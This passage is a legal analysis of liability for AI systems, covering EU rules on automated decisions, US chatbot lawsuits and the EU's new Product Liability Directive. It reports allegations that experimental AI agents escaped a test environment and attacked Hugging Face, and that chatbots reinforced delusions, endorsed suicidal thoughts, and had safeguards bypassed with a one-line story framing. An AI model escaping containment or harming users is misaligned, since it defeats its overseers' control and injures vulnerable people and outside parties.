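In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that handing over a formula or algorithm would not be enough. A company might satisfy the duty by explaining how different personal data would have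 changed the result. If it claims that trade secrets prevent disclosure, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Explaining how different data would have changed the result works quite well for a language model, because the bank can test this without access to the model's weights. For example, it might tell the applicant that the model recommended approval in 18 of 20 trials when the bank entered a lower debt and a longer time in the job. But the bank must also explain the principles actually applied, which it may not know. Reasons generated by the model wouldn't meet that requirement unless the bank tested whether they matched how the model reached its result.

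In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

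The member states have resisted part of the change. Barczentewicz reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that their compromise text from May restored the "right not to be subject" and so preserved the approach of the SCHUFA ruling. They moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide courts but isn't binding. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) kept it there in June. The member states agreed their final negotiating position in October, but White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks could not begin until the Parliament had settled its own. The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions agree on a new text.

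## Product and defect: liability for chatbots in American courts

A teenager who talks to a chatbot about being lonely has no decision to ask about, unlike an applicant refused a loan. If the conversations contribute to serious harm, the family's main option in the United States is to sue the company behind the chatbot under product liability law, which is mostly state law and so varies by state.

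The claimant generally has to show four things:

1. The thing that did the harm was a "product".
2. It was defective, usually because of its design or because the seller failed to warn of a danger.
3. The defect caused the injury.
4. The law compensates that kind of injury. Death, physical injury and damage to property usually count, while purely financial loss usually doesn't.

Under strict liability, a claimant who proves that a defective product caused the harm doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. This advantage is smaller in design cases, because a jury often still has to decide whether a safer design was reasonable. If a chatbot is a service rather than a product, the claimant normally has to rely on negligence, which requires proof that the company owed a duty of care and breached it. OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to the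 National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). American courts have to decide the status of software case by case, whereas the EU has addressed it through legislation.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company that made the Character.AI app, its two founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the app. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service. As in *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge had to assume at this stage that the facts in the complaint were true.

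Florida follows an older summary of American case law that gives only physical examples of products, such as a car and a water heater. The newer version defines a product as tangible property, but adds that other things can qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words or images as products. For example, when families blamed killings on video games and films, judges treated the disc or cassette as a product, but not what it communicates.

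Courts disagree about whether social media is a product. A California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state compared particular functions of social media apps to physical goods. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a driver had hit someone, allegedly because the ride-hailing app Lyft was distracting. The court there treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than any idea expressed in it.

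In her complaint, Garcia objected both to what the characters wrote to her son and to the app's design, which she said lacked age checks and a way to report problems and gave the characters human mannerisms. Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

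The line between design and content is easy to draw for an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters write, but much harder to draw for a language model's behaviour. The human mannerisms in the complaint include "Uhm" and a stutter, which are only text. Training a model to be agreeable is a design choice, but it affects the content of nearly every answer. The safeguards most likely to help a person in crisis, such as detecting suicidal thoughts and changing the model's response, are also close to the content side of the line.

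Lawsuits over bad information may be harder to win on this reasoning. In July 2026 a pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medicine that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In both cases the alleged danger is the advice itself. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for mistakes in an encyclopedia of mushrooms, reasoning that the information in a book is not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A medication schedule calculated for one patient seems closer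 to a chart than to a book, but general advice about chest pain may not be.

### How the case ended, and what courts have done since

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties then settled before the court reached the merits. So no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. For the purposes of Garcia's complaint, Conway did answer whether the chatbot was a product. Mondaq describes the question as still open, which is true of the law in general.

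Her ruling doesn't bind other courts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as evidence that courts are extending the reasoning of the social media cases to AI. Goldman, a law professor, is more critical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Goldman thinks the heartbreaking facts, the novelty of the technology and the judge's uncertainty about it confused her analysis.

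Later rulings on chatbots have mostly been procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge let a family's suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide continue despite a related case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The decision did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Two tests for a defective design

Even if a chatbot is a product, the claimant still has to show that it was defective. Courts use two main tests for this, and the court in *Garcia* didn't need to choose between them.

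Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A toaster that catches fire fails this test without expert evidence. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed the test in 2015 and declined to make claimants prove that a safer design was available.

The test works for a chatbot's worst failures, because no parent expects a homework helper to encourage a child to self-harm. The test gives less guidance on how agreeable a chatbot should be, or how soon it should suggest that a lonely user talk to someone else. Most people know chatbots make mistakes, and the developer's disclaimers remind them. But a company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers raises the standard that a jury can reasonably apply.

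The risk-utility test usually requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. California allows claimants to use either this test or the consumer-expectations test, but restricts the latter to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Under California's risk-utility test, if the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

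### Pricing a safeguard

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, and its developer could add a safeguard that recognises signs of a crisis, stops any role-play and directs the user to help. All the numbers here are invented:

- Without the safeguard, the chatbot contributes to 20 serious injuries a year.
- The safeguard would prevent 40% of them, or eight.
- A court values each injury at $10 million, so the yearly benefit is $80 million.
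- Running the safeguard costs $1 per user, or $10 million a year.
- It interrupts 200,000 harmless conversations a year, at a cost of $50 each in lost usefulness, which adds another $10 million.

The safeguard costs $20 million and prevents $80 million of harm, so a jury could easily find the chatbot defective without it. The safeguard would break even if it prevented only two injuries a year. At the same 40% success rate, this would happen if the chatbot contributed to five injuries a year, or one for every two million users.

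The right comparison is between the chatbot with the safeguard and the same chatbot without it, so only the usefulness lost by adding the safeguard counts against adding it. The developer might argue that its chatbot also helps millions of people write, study and work, which is worth far more than $80 million, but the safeguard wouldn't remove most of that value.

### What is hard to measure

The calculation assumes that somebody knows the number of injuries. Suppose another 1,000 of the ten million users suffer similar injuries each year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If the developer runs a year-long trial in which half the users get the safeguard, it should expect about 510 injuries among users without the safeguard and 506 among users with it. Chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about 32, so the trial could not reliably detect a difference of four. It would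 need roughly 2.5 billion users for the expected difference to reach a z-score of two.

The parties therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can simulate conversations and count dangerous answers, or have clinicians read real ones. These methods show how the chatbot behaves, but not how often its behaviour leads to injury. Internal warnings from employees may persuade a jury more than either method. The uncertainty hurts whichever party bears the burden of proof, which is the developer in California and the claimant in states where the claimant must prove the whole case.

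A general-purpose model adds another difficulty, because the safeguard's value depends on what people are doing. The same totals might break down like this:

| Use | Users | Injuries prevented | Benefit | Harmless conversations interrupted | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conversation | 2 million | 7.5 | $75m | 60,000 | $5m | $70m |
| Fiction, medicine and social work | 1 million | 0.4 | $4m | 120,000 | $7m | −$3m |
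| Coding and everything else | 7 million | 0.1 | $1m | 20,000 | $8m | −$7m |
| All uses | 10 million | 8 | $80m | 200,000 | $20m | $60m |

For novelists and nurses, who have good reasons to discuss distressing subjects, the safeguard does more harm than good. On these figures, the best design would use it only in personal conversations. But those can be hard to identify, since a student may move from homework to loneliness in one evening, and a person in crisis may present a question as research for a story. The developer of a narrow companion app has to fill in only the first row, while the developer of a general-purpose model has thousands of rows, and a change to the model that improves results in one may worsen them in another.

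### Warnings and causation

A claimant can also argue that the seller failed to warn about a danger. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the risks, and Conway found that sufficient without requiring Garcia to show a history of heeding warnings. But in Florida a failure-to-warn claim fails if the claimant didn't read the warning or already knew about the danger. As chatbot lawsuits get more publicity, companies will find it easier to argue that parents already knew the risks.

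It's also unclear what a general-purpose model's warning should contain. A medicine's leaflet can list the known side effects. A complete list of a chatbot's risks would have to cover medical mistakes, bad tax advice, emotional dependence and much else, and few people would read it. A warning that appears when a conversation becomes risky would be more useful, but it depends on detecting the risk, as the safeguard does.

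Causation is hard to prove in cases of self-harm because several things usually contribute, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company had a special relationship with her son, because it did not have custody of him. She accepted a more general argument that the defendants created a foreseeable risk they could control when they released the app. That was enough to allege a duty of care for the negligence claim, but Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that the app caused her son's death.

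Courts may be less receptive to claims from organisations that bear costs indirectly. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### The private suits against OpenAI

The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, the most prominent of the private suits, in San Francisco in August 2025 after his death. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate it with similar California cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. Coordination lets one judge handle trial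 preparation but does not decide whether any claim is valid.

The claimants suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the claimants, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The organisation and its partners filed four more suits in October. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

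Other suits come from people who never used the chatbot. A woman has sued in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources online and didn't encourage illegal activity.

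### The suits by attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long passages of text, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. With Florida's suit from June, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

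The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe, particularly for children, when they weren't. They also object to its collection of children's data. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and bad tax advice. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of AI agents.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws. These laws avoid several problems that families face. They generally apply to services as well as goods, so it matters much less whether ChatGPT is a "product". A state can also usually prove that a company made misleading claims without proving that the chatbot caused a particular injury. Conway let Garcia's own deceptive-practices claim go ahead, partly because the app's characters allegedly insisted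 they were real people.

A deception claim depends largely on what the company told the public, so a developer that promised less would be harder to sue, even if its chatbot was no safer.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the suing states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

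California sued OpenAI on November 16, but over a different problem (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. Product liability would be a poor fit, because OpenAI had not released the experimental models and the alleged victim was not using them.

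### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court-awarded damages. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the amendment protected them because users have a right to receive what the app produces. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech.

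She reasoned that speech is expressive, and that the defendants had compared a chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words express anything. She also cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a content decision to an AI tool.

This is the weakest part of the ruling. If the right belongs to the listener, it is not obvious why a human must have chosen the words. A user can learn a political argument from a chatbot just as they can from a pamphlet. Developers also make many deliberate choices about how their models answer. An appeals court could well find that at least some output is protected.

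That wouldn't end every case, because a rule that requires age checks or limits on late-night use doesn't depend on the content of any message. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a ruling against Meta in which the court distinguished between harm caused by a platform's content and harm caused by its design features. Meta expects to overturn that ruling on appeal, and the outcome will matter to AI companies too.

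### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social media company if a user posts something defamatory. But the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A language model generates its answers, so its developer seems to be at least partly responsible for creating them.

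OpenAI has been cautious about using Section 230 as a defence. At a Senate hearing, a senator reminded its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 doesn't apply to generative AI, according to a transcript in Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*. OpenAI also chose not to use the defence in *Walters*, the defamation case it won in Georgia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company saw no reason to risk an unfavourable ruling on Section 230 when it could win without it.

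Conway did not address Section 230, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts seem increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least when a defendant asks for early dismissal. The defence is most plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. OpenAI's claim that its answers to the Florida gunman came from public sources resembles this defence, but a chatbot that selects and rewrites facts for one user does more than pass on another person's text.

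The speech defence also makes it harder for a developer to argue that a chatbot's answers are somebody else's content, because that defence stresses the developer's own expressive choices.

### When the user misuses the chatbot

In its November 2025 answer to the *Raine* complaint, OpenAI argued that misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. It pointed to its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit bypassing its safeguards.

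Under product liability law, a company generally has to design for misuse that it can reasonably foresee. It is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of use, but even foreseeable misuse may not be preventable. The internet law scholar Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got round them. That seems right when the user spends hours defeating several layers of protection. But if a user can get round a safeguard with one sentence about writing a story, that is evidence that the safeguard wasn't reasonable. In many states the jury can also divide responsibility, so misuse reduces the damages without defeating the claim.

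Blaming the user helps a company less when the person suing is a third party who did nothing wrong. The company's better argument is that it couldn't have known what the user would do, but that argument is much weaker once someone has warned it about a particular person. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

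### When another company builds the product

OpenAI made both ChatGPT and the model behind it. If a small company builds a companion app on a developer's model, the rule on component parts decides whether the developer is liable too. A supplier of a component is liable in either of two situations:

- The component itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

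The supplier of a non-defective component generally isn't liable for what another company builds with it. A steel company, for example, doesn't have to check the design of every ladder made from its steel.

Garcia used this rule against Google. She alleged that Google engineers originally built the model behind Character.AI, that Google contributed technology to the app, and that it provided the cloud computing the app needed. Conway held that making similar technology public would not by itself make Google a supplier, but that the allegations together were sufficient. Google denied creating, designing or managing any component of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

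On its own, the reasoning about cloud computing goes too far. Character.AI couldn't run without processors, but the same reasoning would cover the company that supplied its electricity. In an earlier case that Conway cited, a company that designed car seats with the carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them. Renting out computers seems a weaker connection than that. The claim that Google built the model is much stronger, but *Garcia* settled before anyone had to prove it.

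Whether a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is liable probably depends on where the dangerous behaviour comes from. If the app company instructs the model to act as a jealous partner and doesn't check users' ages, the developer can argue that it supplied a sound component. If the developer's engineers helped to tune the model for that app, the developer could be liable by the second route. And if the model tends to reinforce delusions in almost any app, the defect is arguably in the component, so the developer could be liable even if it had never heard of the app.

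An expert could test this by replaying the conversation with the app's instructions removed. If the model still behaves dangerously, that is evidence against the developer. But the app company may have fine-tuned the model, and the developer may have withdrawn the original version. The meaning of "sound" is also unclear for a component with no specific purpose. A switch can be tested against its rated current, but a model that suits a novelist may be dangerous in a companion app for teenagers.

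Unlike a steel company, which loses control of its product when it sells it, a developer usually runs the model on its own computers and can often see how customers use it. That may support a negligence claim if the developer notices a dangerous app and keeps serving it. A developer that publishes its model's weights has much less control after release and a better defence if someone else removes the safeguards.

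### Federal and state bills

Senators have proposed federal bills that would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It would settle the first question in *Garcia*, but claimants would still have to prove a defect and causation. The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their model to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails.

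Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It covers every company in the supply chain, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. A second state law, in force since the same month, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The duty falls on the company that offers the chatbot to users, so a developer that only supplies the model to a companion app probably isn't covered.

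## Strict liability for software under the EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes companies strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It largely settles for the EU whether a chatbot is a product, a question American courts still have to decide.

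The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market from December 9, 2026. The original text set the start a day later, but in May the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software.

### Software, information and components

The directive treats software as a product regardless of how a company delivers it. An app on a phone, a model that a developer runs in its own data centre and a free chatbot are all products, as long as the company supplies them in the course of business. OpenAI's argument in the United States that ChatGPT is a service would therefore not help it under the directive.

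Information, however, is not a product under the new directive. The legislators gave media files, e-books and bare source code as examples. The exclusion could matter a great deal when the complaint is about bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the tip was injured. The court held, under the 1985 directive, that wrong health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

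The claimant has the better argument that the directive covers a chatbot's answer, though no court has ruled on it. A developer could compare the answer to the horseradish tip, but the newspaper printed the same words for everyone, while a chatbot works out a reply to one person's symptoms. The legislators also recognised that software can cause damage "through its execution", and the reply exists only because the model ran. Many AI systems only produce information, so excluding information broadly would remove much of what the legislators deliberately included. The developer's comparison is strongest when a chatbot merely repeats a web page.

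The directive also covers components, meaning anything a maker builds into a product or connects to it. Components include "related services", digital services that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a satnav. A general-purpose model behind a health app is a component whether a court calls it software or a related service.

A product's maker is liable for the components it supplies or agrees to, but not for everything that could technically be connected. For example, a health app company is responsible for a model built into its app, but a fitness tracker's maker isn't responsible for the answer a chatbot gives when the tracker's owner copies readings into it.

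Under the 1985 rules, a maker could generally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The new directive removes that defence for software and updates that the maker still controls, and control lasts as long as the maker can supply updates. The developer of a hosted model therefore can't escape liability by arguing that a dangerous change came after launch. Makers have no general duty to supply updates, but they can be liable for harm caused by the lack of an update needed for safety.

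### What makes software defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Judges consider what the public can expect, not what the individual user expected. The test resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and the claimant doesn't have to propose a safer design.

When deciding whether a product is defective, judges have to consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, the needs of its intended users and any use that the maker could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, particularly by children. A warning such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

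Judges must also consider how any ability to learn after release affects the product. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggested that, under the proposal for the directive, a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning might count as beyond its maker's control. On that view, the maker of a therapy chatbot probably wouldn't be negligent if the chatbot unexpectedly encouraged self-harm. The final text makes this defence very difficult. Liability doesn't depend on negligence, and a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Control depends on whether the company can update the product, not on whether it can predict the product's behaviour.

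The directive sets no acceptable error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors wrongly reassure 20 of every 1,000 people who are having a heart attack, and a health app wrongly reassures five. A court that judges the app as a whole may decide that it is as safe as the public can expect, and all five would lose their claims. If the court treats each dangerous answer like one bad bottle from a good factory, all five can win. The second approach fits the purpose of strict liability, which is to make producers pay for rare failures. But every user has the same software, so a wrong answer looks more like a weakness in the design than a fault in one unit. The choice between these approaches could matter more than any of the new rules on evidence.

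### A claim over bad health advice

Suppose a small German company launches a symptom app in February 2027. It rents a general-purpose model from an American developer, writes the model's instructions and sells the app under its own name. A user reports chest pain and sweating. The app suggests that she has indigestion and should rest, so she waits six hours before going to hospital, and a heart attack leaves her with lasting damage.

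She has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Her medical records show the damage, but the companies hold the evidence she needs to prove the defect. If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and a cardiologist's opinion, the court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to create new documents, such as a table showing how often the app gave similar advice. The court has to keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

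This duty applies only to defendants, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The app company may have no records of how the developer trained or tested its model, so she has good reason to sue the developer too. In the American case against it, Workday kept its bias tests from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had directed the testing. That may be harder in Europe, because many member states don't protect communications with in-house lawyers, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

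She can also rely on presumptions, which the defendants may try to rebut. The court has to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- Proving the defect would be excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect is likely.

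The safety-rule presumption could help the claimant a great deal. An app that its maker sells for assessing symptoms is probably a medical device in the EU. If the company never put it through the required checks, the claimant can use that failure as evidence of a defect. A general chatbot with a consistent disclaimer may not be a medical device, in which case its developer would avoid both this presumption and medical device law.

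The malfunction presumption is less promising. The legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes, whereas bad advice can look perfectly normal.

The legislators clearly wrote the remaining ground, excessive difficulty, with AI in mind. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even why its workings make her case hard to prove. If an expert submitted her message to the app 100 times and it recommended rest 30 times, she would have good evidence that a defect is likely.

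Similar rules apply to causation. Once the patient has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect, judging mainly by similar cases. There may be few such cases in the early years, so she may have to rely on medical statistics. Suppose 4% of patients who arrive promptly suffer this kind of damage, against 10% of those who arrive six hours late, as she did. Of every ten late patients with the damage, four would have suffered it anyway, so there is a 60% chance that the delay caused hers. Many national courts normally require a high degree of probability, and 60% might not satisfy them. If the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult, she only has to show that the link is likely. The directive doesn't give a percentage for this, but 60% should be enough.

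### Which company has to pay

Three kinds of company could be liable, depending on how the app was built:

| Defendant | What the claimant must establish | Defence particular to its role |
|---|---|---|
| App company | The app was defective and caused the injury | None; it also answers for components it chose |
| Model developer | The model was itself defective, made the app defective and so caused the injury | The app's design or the app company's instructions caused the defect |
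| Company that substantially modified the model | It made a substantial change outside the original maker's control, and the modified product was defective and caused the injury | The defect lies in a part that it didn't change |

The app company is the easiest to sue because the claimant doesn't have to work out which company's contribution failed. The app company can't avoid liability by blaming the model. If the app company and the model's developer are both liable, the claimant can collect the full amount from either, and neither company's terms of use can remove that right.

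Proving that the model itself was defective is harder. If the app company's instructions were to send everyone with chest pain to hospital and the model didn't, the evidence against the developer is strong. If the instructions were to avoid alarming people, the developer can argue that they caused the defect, but has to prove it. The developer's terms may also prohibit medical use, which affects how it presented the model, but health questions are an easily foreseeable use when hundreds of millions of people ask them. A model is plausibly defective if it mishandles common emergencies in many apps, but probably not if it fails only when combined with a particular app's instructions.

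A model's developer can be liable under the directive even if it never dealt with the injured person. By contrast, device law and bank guidance put their duties mainly on companies further down the supply chain.

An app company that pays the claimant can seek reimbursement from the developer under national law, unless it has waived that right by contract. The directive lets very small software suppliers negotiate such waivers with the companies that use their components. It does not protect a small app company that has to accept a large developer's terms.

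### Fine-tuned and open models

Suppose a third company fine-tunes the model for medicine and sells it to the app company. If the fine-tuning is a "substantial modification" outside the developer's control, the third company counts as the maker of the modified model. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a hazard, increases one or changes the nature of one.

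These tests fit a general-purpose model badly. A developer that sells a model for other companies to adapt has probably foreseen medical fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning might not count as a substantial change. The company that fine-tuned the model would usually still be liable, because it developed a product and sold it under its own name. It is harder to determine whether the original developer is also liable.

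A modification is within a developer's control if the developer "authorises or consents to" it. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own platform could therefore remain responsible for the fine-tuned model. Read literally, the same words might also cover a developer that publishes its weights under a licence allowing anyone to change them. That developer would then be liable for harm caused by a model whose safeguards a stranger had removed, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

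The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for free use is probably exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is liable for the model's defects. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its cloud service is a borderline case. Many "open" models may also fall outside the exemption, because the definition of free and open-source software requires openly shared source code and the freedom to use, change and redistribute the software.

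### Other defences and foreign makers

A company has a defence if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. Showing that the company itself didn't know isn't enough. Chest pain is among the first things anyone testing health advice should try, which would weaken a developer's argument that nobody could have found one bad answer among endless possible questions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany and eight other countries have chosen to keep this defence. Finland's draft law leaves it out.

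A court can reduce the compensation if the user was also at fault, for example by ignoring a clear instruction to call an ambulance, but not because someone else contributed to the harm. If a hacker exploits a weakness that made the app defective, the company still owes the full amount.

If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. An app store may be liable if an ordinary consumer would think the store, or a trader under its control, was supplying the app, and the store fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month. This might help someone injured by an app like "AI Doctor", whose maker was in Hong Kong. But most app stores name the seller, which makes the first condition hard to meet.

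### When does a hosted model reach the market?

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market, or first used, after the cut-off. A product is "placed on the market" when a company first supplies it in the EU, so each kettle a factory makes has its own date. A hosted model has no separate units to date this way, because its users all share one service, which the developer may change several times a month.

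Suppose the developer launched the model in October 2026, the German app began using it in February 2027 and the injury happened in June. If the launch date counts, the new directive covers the app but not the model inside it, and the app company might be the only one facing strict liability under the new rules. If the relevant date is instead when the developer first gave the app company access, the directive covers both.

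According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat offering a model through an API (a connection for other companies' software) as placing it on the market. That supports treating online access as a form of supply under the Product Liability Directive, but it doesn't settle which date matters for a model that keeps changing.

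Under the directive, a product counts as newly supplied when it is substantially modified, even if the modification comes from an update or the system's own continuous learning. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that any "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules, but this is broader than the text, under which a minor update has no such effect. A developer could also claim that it foresaw all later updates in its first risk assessment, so none of them was substantial. If that argument succeeded, a more thorough assessment would keep a model under the old law for longer, which would be a strange result.

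The most sensible solution is to treat each major version as a new product, because developers test, name and sell versions separately. Dating everything from the launch of the service would lead to absurd results. A claim expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so unless the service was substantially modified, most claims would expire in November 2032, even if a model released in summer 2032 caused the injury. If courts go by version, the transitional problem will mostly disappear within a few years, as developers retire their older models.

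### Which countries are ready

Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's survey gives the position in late summer:

| Status in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
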